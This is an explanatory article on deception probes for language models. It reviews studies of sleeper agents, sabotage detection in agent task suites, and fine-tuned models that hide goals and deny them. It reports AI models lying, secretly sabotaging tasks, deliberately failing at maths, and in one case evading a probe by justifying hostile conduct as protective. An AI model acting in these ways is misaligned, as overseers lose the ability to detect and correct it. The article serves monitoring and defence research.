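Suppose two coordinates at some layer are always 1 or −1, and the model is deceiving the user exactly when their signs differ. The deceptive vectors are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the honest ones are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The coordinates fully determine the class, but no straight line separates the two classes, so a linear probe misclassifies at least one of the four vectors. If a later layer multiplies the two coordinates and stores the product, a linear probe at that layer can separate the classes.

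A linear probe with a perfect score may still have learned the wrong thing. If every deceptive training example is a sales pitch and every honest one is a science lesson, the probe can separate them by detecting sales talk. It will do just as well on new examples of the same two kinds, but it will also flag honest sales pitches as deceptive.

A large activation norm isn't evidence for any of the three conditions. As explained earlier, uniform growth doesn't change how well a linear probe can separate the classes. Adding the same vector of length 1,000 to every activation would make the norm very large without adding any information about deception. Neither change would stop a probe from relying on sales talk. The norm isn't a useful guide to the best layer, even though norms and probe accuracy may both rise over the first half of a model because both depend on what the sublayers add.

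### From sleeper agents to intent probes

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used simple probes to detect sleeper agents, models trained to behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. Standard safety training had failed to remove this behaviour. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) reports that these were difference-of-means probes with AUROCs above 0.99. They needed very little training data, just contrasting answers to general questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" However, the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, and planted behaviour may be easier to detect than behaviour that emerges by accident.

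Haralambiev applied the same method to Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Two altered versions of each model gave hostile replies to one kind of question and behaved normally otherwise. The "Liar" simply gave the hostile reply, while the "Fanatic" had learned to justify its hostility as a way of protecting the user. The intent probe read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Its score was

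score = (w·x − m_D) / (m_H − m_D)

where m_D and m_H are the average projections of the deceptive and honest calibration answers. A deceptive answer therefore scores about 0 and an honest one about 1 at any layer. Uniform growth cancels, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor.

The table gives the share of test prompts that the probe flagged as deceptive, averaged over the layers in each range:

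| Model and layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B, 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| Mistral 7B, 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B, 11–16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, 17–24 | 100% | 0% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 4B, 25–33 | 78% | 64% | 100% |

Haralambiev concludes that intent forms in the middle layers. Those layers separate the Liar from the original model best, but the probe still flagged a third or more of the original model's prompts there, even though that model had done nothing wrong.

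The averages also obscure abrupt changes between layers. In Mistral, the probes at layers 16 and 17 flagged the original model on every prompt, while those at layers 18 to 25 never did. Seven of those eight probes also flagged the Liar on every prompt. Layers 22 to 25, which are outside the range Haralambiev emphasizes, worked better than layers 16 and 17, which are inside it. Every single-layer rate is a multiple of 25%, which suggests there were only about four test prompts. That is enough to show a large difference between the Liar and the Fanatic, but not to rank neighbouring layers.

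### Models that believe they are right

The Fanatic was as hostile as the Liar, yet in the middle layers the probe flagged it less often than it flagged the original model. Haralambiev's explanation is that these probes detect a conflict between what a model does and what it represents as right, and that a model has no such conflict if it represents its harmful conduct as helpful.

Changing the layer doesn't clearly solve this. At layer 26 of Mistral, the probe flagged both altered versions on every prompt and the original model on only a quarter of them. But at layers 29 to 31 it flagged all three models on every prompt, and in Gemma's late layers, the probe flagged the original model more often than the Fanatic. With 22 layers and so few prompts, one layer could easily look good by chance.

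A second probe read the activations after the model had written its reasoning. At all 16 layers reported for Mistral, it flagged the Liar every time but never flagged the Fanatic. The Fanatic's average score was about 10, on a scale where honest calibration answers average 1. A score that high means the activations were far outside the range used to calibrate the probe, where its output is hard to interpret. When the Fanatic processed a justification with much the same meaning but written by someone else, the probe flagged it every time. The evasion therefore depends on the exact words the model produces, so "belief" is a tentative explanation.

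Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can predict a model's misbehaviour better than chance if the misbehaviour follows a pattern that looks random to anyone without a secret key. The tested models are far from this case, because a simple text classifier could recognize the topic that triggered their misbehaviour. The proof therefore doesn't explain why the probe failed on these models, and that failure is evidence about one kind of probe.

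### Training on known falsehoods

Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes are meant to detect statements that the model believes to be false, which is a narrower target than deceptive intent. A model that sincerely believes its conduct is right may not make any such statements. But a factual question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" could still expose it, because a false answer would be a lie even if the model thinks its conduct was right. They did not test this on models like the Fanatic.

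Their training set, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 families, and half end in a knowing falsehood. About three quarters come from existing datasets, with an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. In another 18%, models lied in games, under instructions or pressure, or after the assistant had been acting disreputably. In most cases the falsehood is clear from the transcript or contradicts well-known facts, so the same labels work for any competent model. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Most settings are artificial, and only 5.5% of the transcripts include written reasoning.

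The probes read six layers, spread evenly from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. In the 60-layer Qwen3.5-397B, these are layers 18, 25, 33, 40, 48 and 54. The study used the same relative depths for every model, so it doesn't show whether another set would work better.

Two of the four probe designs average the scores of six separate single-token probes, which are linear in one design and small neural networks in the other. The other two, the EFC and axial probes described earlier, read all six layers jointly. They also read every token in the last user and assistant turns, so any advantage they have could come from the extra tokens rather than from reading the layers jointly.

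### Averaging scores from several layers

An average of raw projections gives more weight to layers with larger scales, so a poor layer can outweigh a good one. Suppose layer A's scores have class means of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in each class. Layer B separates the classes poorly, with means of 0 and 0.5 and the same standard deviation. If layer B's activations are then scaled up by a factor of 8, its means become 0 and 4 and its standard deviation becomes 8.

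If the two layers' errors are independent, the raw sum has class means 6 apart and a standard deviation of √(1² + 8²), or about 8.1. Layer B supplies 98% of the variance. An average is half the sum and has the same AUROC:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Layer A alone | 0.92 |
| Layer B alone | 0.64 |
| Average of raw scores | 0.70 |
| Average after giving both the same standard deviation | 0.89 |
| Best weighted average | 0.93 |

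Adding a second layer makes the detector much worse when the two layers' scores are on different scales. Putting the scores on the same scale removes most of this loss, but a plain average still weights a weak layer as heavily as a strong one. Only a weighted average beats layer A alone, and the gain is small.

The scaling and sigmoid described earlier limit this problem in the FIBS probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues also score each transcript twice, once with "No." as the model's reply to the added question and once with "Yes.", and subtract the truthful version's score from the lie's. Each layer therefore contributes a number between −1 and 1 to the average, and a bias that affects both replies equally mostly cancels. They also planned to drop any layer whose training loss stayed above 0.6 (guessing would give 0.69). No layer was dropped from any final probe, so the average weighted all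 six equally.

### Results on sabotage

The main tests used two sets of simulated tasks for AI agents, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. The agent works on a task for a user, and in some runs it also has secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. On SHADE-Arena, the researchers ran each model 700 times across 14 scenarios. After every step, they added a question about unrequested actions and scored the two possible replies. A detector should flag the first step that serves the side task and every step after it.

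The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. These gaps are small, but the difference was large at a strict threshold. On BashArena runs by Qwen3.5-397B, at a 1% false-positive rate, the EFC probe caught 73% of the steps it should have flagged, while Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 35%.

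The comparison between probe designs depends on the model. The table shows how well each design did on held-out FIBS transcripts and what share of sabotage steps it caught on SHADE-Arena at a 1% false-positive rate:

| Model and measure | Linear, six layers averaged | Neural network, six layers averaged | EFC | Axial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, AUROC on FIBS | 0.923 | 0.917 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
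| Kimi K3, sabotage caught | 16.4% | 30.5% | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra, AUROC on FIBS | 0.969 | 0.982 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra, sabotage caught | 45.6% | 39.2% | 29.1% | 29.9% |

(For the two averaged designs, the FIBS figure is the mean AUROC of the six separate layers.)

The joint probes were far better on Kimi K3, but on Nemotron-3 Ultra the linear probes caught the most sabotage. A developer who picked a design for Nemotron by its score on held-out FIBS data would have chosen the axial probe, which caught about a third fewer sabotage steps than the linear probes. Those held-out transcripts come from the same 28 families as the training data, so they don't test transfer.

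The researchers set each threshold on the same harmless steps they used for testing, which guarantees a false-positive rate of about 1%. An operator has to set the threshold in advance, so may get worse results. The probes also didn't beat every text monitor in every test. On Kimi K3's SHADE-Arena runs, the text monitor GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1% of the sabotage steps at the same false-positive rate, slightly more than the EFC probe. That figure includes requests blocked by GPT-6.1 Sol's provider, which were counted as alarms.

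### Kimi K3 at 4 bits

The results on Kimi K3 also give some evidence about probes on a quantized model. The researchers ran Kimi K3 from its released checkpoint in MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, and the other models at 16 bits. For Kimi K3, the EFC and axial probes both reached an AUROC of about 0.98 on SHADE-Arena, so probes can detect sabotage well on a 4-bit model when they are trained on that model.

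There was no 16-bit version of Kimi K3 to compare, so the test doesn't measure the effect of quantization. It also doesn't show that a probe trained at 16 bits would work at 4. The linear probes did worse on Kimi K3, with an AUROC of 0.89, but quantization is only one of many differences between the models. On held-out FIBS data, the linear probes for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-397B had almost the same AUROC, 0.923 and 0.925, so the Kimi probes were weaker mainly when they had to transfer to a new task.

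### Results on hidden goals

In another set of tests, the researchers questioned eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.6-27B. Each version had a hidden goal or habit, such as inventing citations, and denied it when asked. The probes had to distinguish these false denials from true denials of goals that the model didn't have. The wording alone isn't enough to tell them apart, because the same denial may be true for one model and false for another.

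The four designs performed almost equally well when the model's reasoning was removed and a question about truthfulness was added, with median AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.91. However, the axial probe's median recall was only 40% at a 2% false-positive rate.

The layer mattered more in a second comparison, which used seven of the models, kept the written reasoning and added no question. The axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94. Single-layer linear probes ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 depending on which of the four deepest layers they read, so a bad choice of layer could lower the AUROC by about 0.12. On the model that deliberately fails at maths, the best single layer (0.79) beat the axial probe (0.70), but nobody could have identified that layer without the test results.

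Two of the models help show whether a probe fails because the activations lack the information or because the probe can't read it. For comparison, the researchers used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It read all 64 layers and every token of the transcript. On a model that secretly assumes the user is a woman, the oracle had an AUROC of 0.99, while the axial probe had only 0.81. The activations evidently contained information that the probe failed to extract.

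The model that fails at maths was hard to detect for both the axial probe (AUROC 0.63) and the oracle (0.80). When the researchers put an example of the model's bad maths earlier in the conversation, the axial probe's AUROC rose to 0.93 at the same layers. They suggest that the model may not represent its hidden habit when nothing in the conversation brings it up. If so, using a different layer would have helped little.

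### A middle layer for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues took a simpler approach for Gemini and probed one layer from the middle of the model. Their probes are for detecting cyberattack requests, which doesn't require determining whether the model itself is honest.

They kept the layer fixed and compared ways of combining the tokens. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens had a test error of 6.18%, on a weighted measure that penalizes false alarms on ordinary traffic most. The design they selected for further tests, which scores short overlapping stretches of text and takes the highest score, had an error of 2.64%. Choosing the best of 100 random starting points for training lowered the error by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

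These results support improving how a probe combines tokens before searching extensively for a better layer. They don't show that the middle layer was the best choice, because the comparison used only that layer. They also concern detecting the topic of a request, which may be easy to read at more layers than a model's knowledge that its own answer is false.

### How much does the layer matter?

The most systematic comparison of layer choice with other decisions is in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Its researchers trained 2,000 linear probes on Gemma 2 9B with factual statements. Each statement appeared under an instruction to be honest and an instruction to be deceptive, and the probe learned to tell the two apart. The researchers varied this pair of instructions, the set of facts, the tokens and the layer, then measured how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained:

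| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The instructions mattered far more than the layer, but their shares of the variance depend on which options the researchers tried. On Gemma, they compared only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, all from the middle and later parts of the model. If AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.10 across instruction pairs and 0.02 across three good layers, and nothing else varied, the layer would explain 0.02² / (0.02² + 0.10²), or about 4% of the variance. If including a very poor early layer raised the standard deviation across layers to 0.10, the layer would explain 50%. The researchers' result therefore shows only that the choice among reasonable layers matters little in this setting.

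The same study gives the clearest evidence that transfer is the main problem. On nine of its ten deception datasets, a probe trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest had an AUROC of at least 0.993, so the information was linearly readable at layer 20. But a probe trained with the standard instructions on simple facts averaged only 0.689 on the same datasets. On one test of lying under pressure, it scored 0.374, worse than chance. In one example, the model was playing a company spokesperson, and the probe flagged a truthful answer that would have embarrassed the company.

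The best single instruction pair, chosen with a small validation set, raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset in hindsight raised it to 0.797, but that figure is optimistic because the choice uses the test results. In a fairer check, the pair that scored best on one half of a dataset also scored best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% for a random choice among the 16 pairs.

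The amount of training data and the wording of the follow-up question also affect detector performance. When Hollinsworth and colleagues increased the training set from 39,000 to 153,000 transcripts, average AUROC on SHADE-Arena rose for all four designs on each of the three largest models. Most gains were 0.01 or less, but the averaged neural networks gained 0.175 on Kimi K3. Changing the follow-up question shifted AUROC by up to 0.33 on the smallest Qwen model, but by no more than 0.06 on Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters.

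### Choosing directions within a layer

Even at a suitable layer, a probe can fail to transfer because it uses the wrong directions. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, a 2026 study of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, tests a remedy that projects the activations onto a small subset of principal components before applying the probe. Principal components are mutually orthogonal directions, ordered by how much the training activations vary along them. With the right subset, probes performed almost as well on three new deception datasets as probes trained on those datasets.

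Finding the right subset is the difficult part, because a developer normally has no labelled examples from the new situation. The study therefore had a language model judge whether the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring texts on each component looked like a general form of deception. Probes restricted to the best-rated components closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the ideal one on a test about reporting insider trading, and 25% on sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. For example, if the ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.70 and the ideal one 0.90, the restricted probes would reach 0.86 and 0.75 respectively.

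The original probes relied most on directions that seemed to reflect surface features of the training data, while the directions that transferred seemed to represent the same contrast more abstractly. This fits the results on Gemma 2 9B, where the information was readable at the chosen layer but the standard probe did not find a direction that transferred.

The size of activations can affect this method too. An outlier feature with very large variance can take up one of the first principal components even if it has nothing to do with deception, so the largest components may not be useful. Standardizing the coordinates first reduces this effect, but it also changes which components the analysis finds.

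### A selection procedure

These results suggest the following procedure for choosing a layer. No single study has tested it as a whole.

1. **Separate the data by task.** Use some kinds of deception for training, different kinds for validation, and a third group for the final test. Splitting one dataset at random would leave similar examples on both sides and hide a failure to transfer, as the Nemotron results illustrate. Each group also needs honest examples that resemble the deceptive ones, such as truthful answers from a model playing a salesperson.

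2. **Normalize the activations at each layer.** Calculate any averages or scaling constants from the training data alone, and tune the penalty on large weights separately for each layer. Don't rank layers by their norm or by how much raw noise they tolerate.

3. **Sweep the layers on the validation tasks.** Six layers between 30% and 90% of the model's depth are a reasonable start, followed by the neighbours of the best one. If the budget allows, include an average of several layers and a probe that reads them jointly. Keep the training examples, instructions and tokens the same across layers, then vary the instructions as well, since they may matter more.

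4. **Compare recall at a fixed false-positive rate.** For each candidate, set the threshold on harmless validation examples and record recall on every task separately, because a good average can hide a complete failure on one of them. Small differences between layers are often luck. With 200 deceptive examples and a true recall of 60%, the measured recall has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. If 20 equally good layers had independent errors, the best would appear 6 or 7 points better than it really is. Real layers make similar errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but a layer whose neighbours also do well is a safer choice than an isolated peak.

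5. **Confirm the choice on untouched data.** Fix the layer, weights, scaling constants and threshold, then run the final test once on the quantized file that users will run. The harmless examples should include the kinds of traffic the monitor will see. One of the Gemini probes flagged 1.9% of short harmless prompts and 44% of very long ones at the same threshold. If the detector fails and the team goes back to choose another layer, it needs new test data, because the old test set has now influenced the choice.
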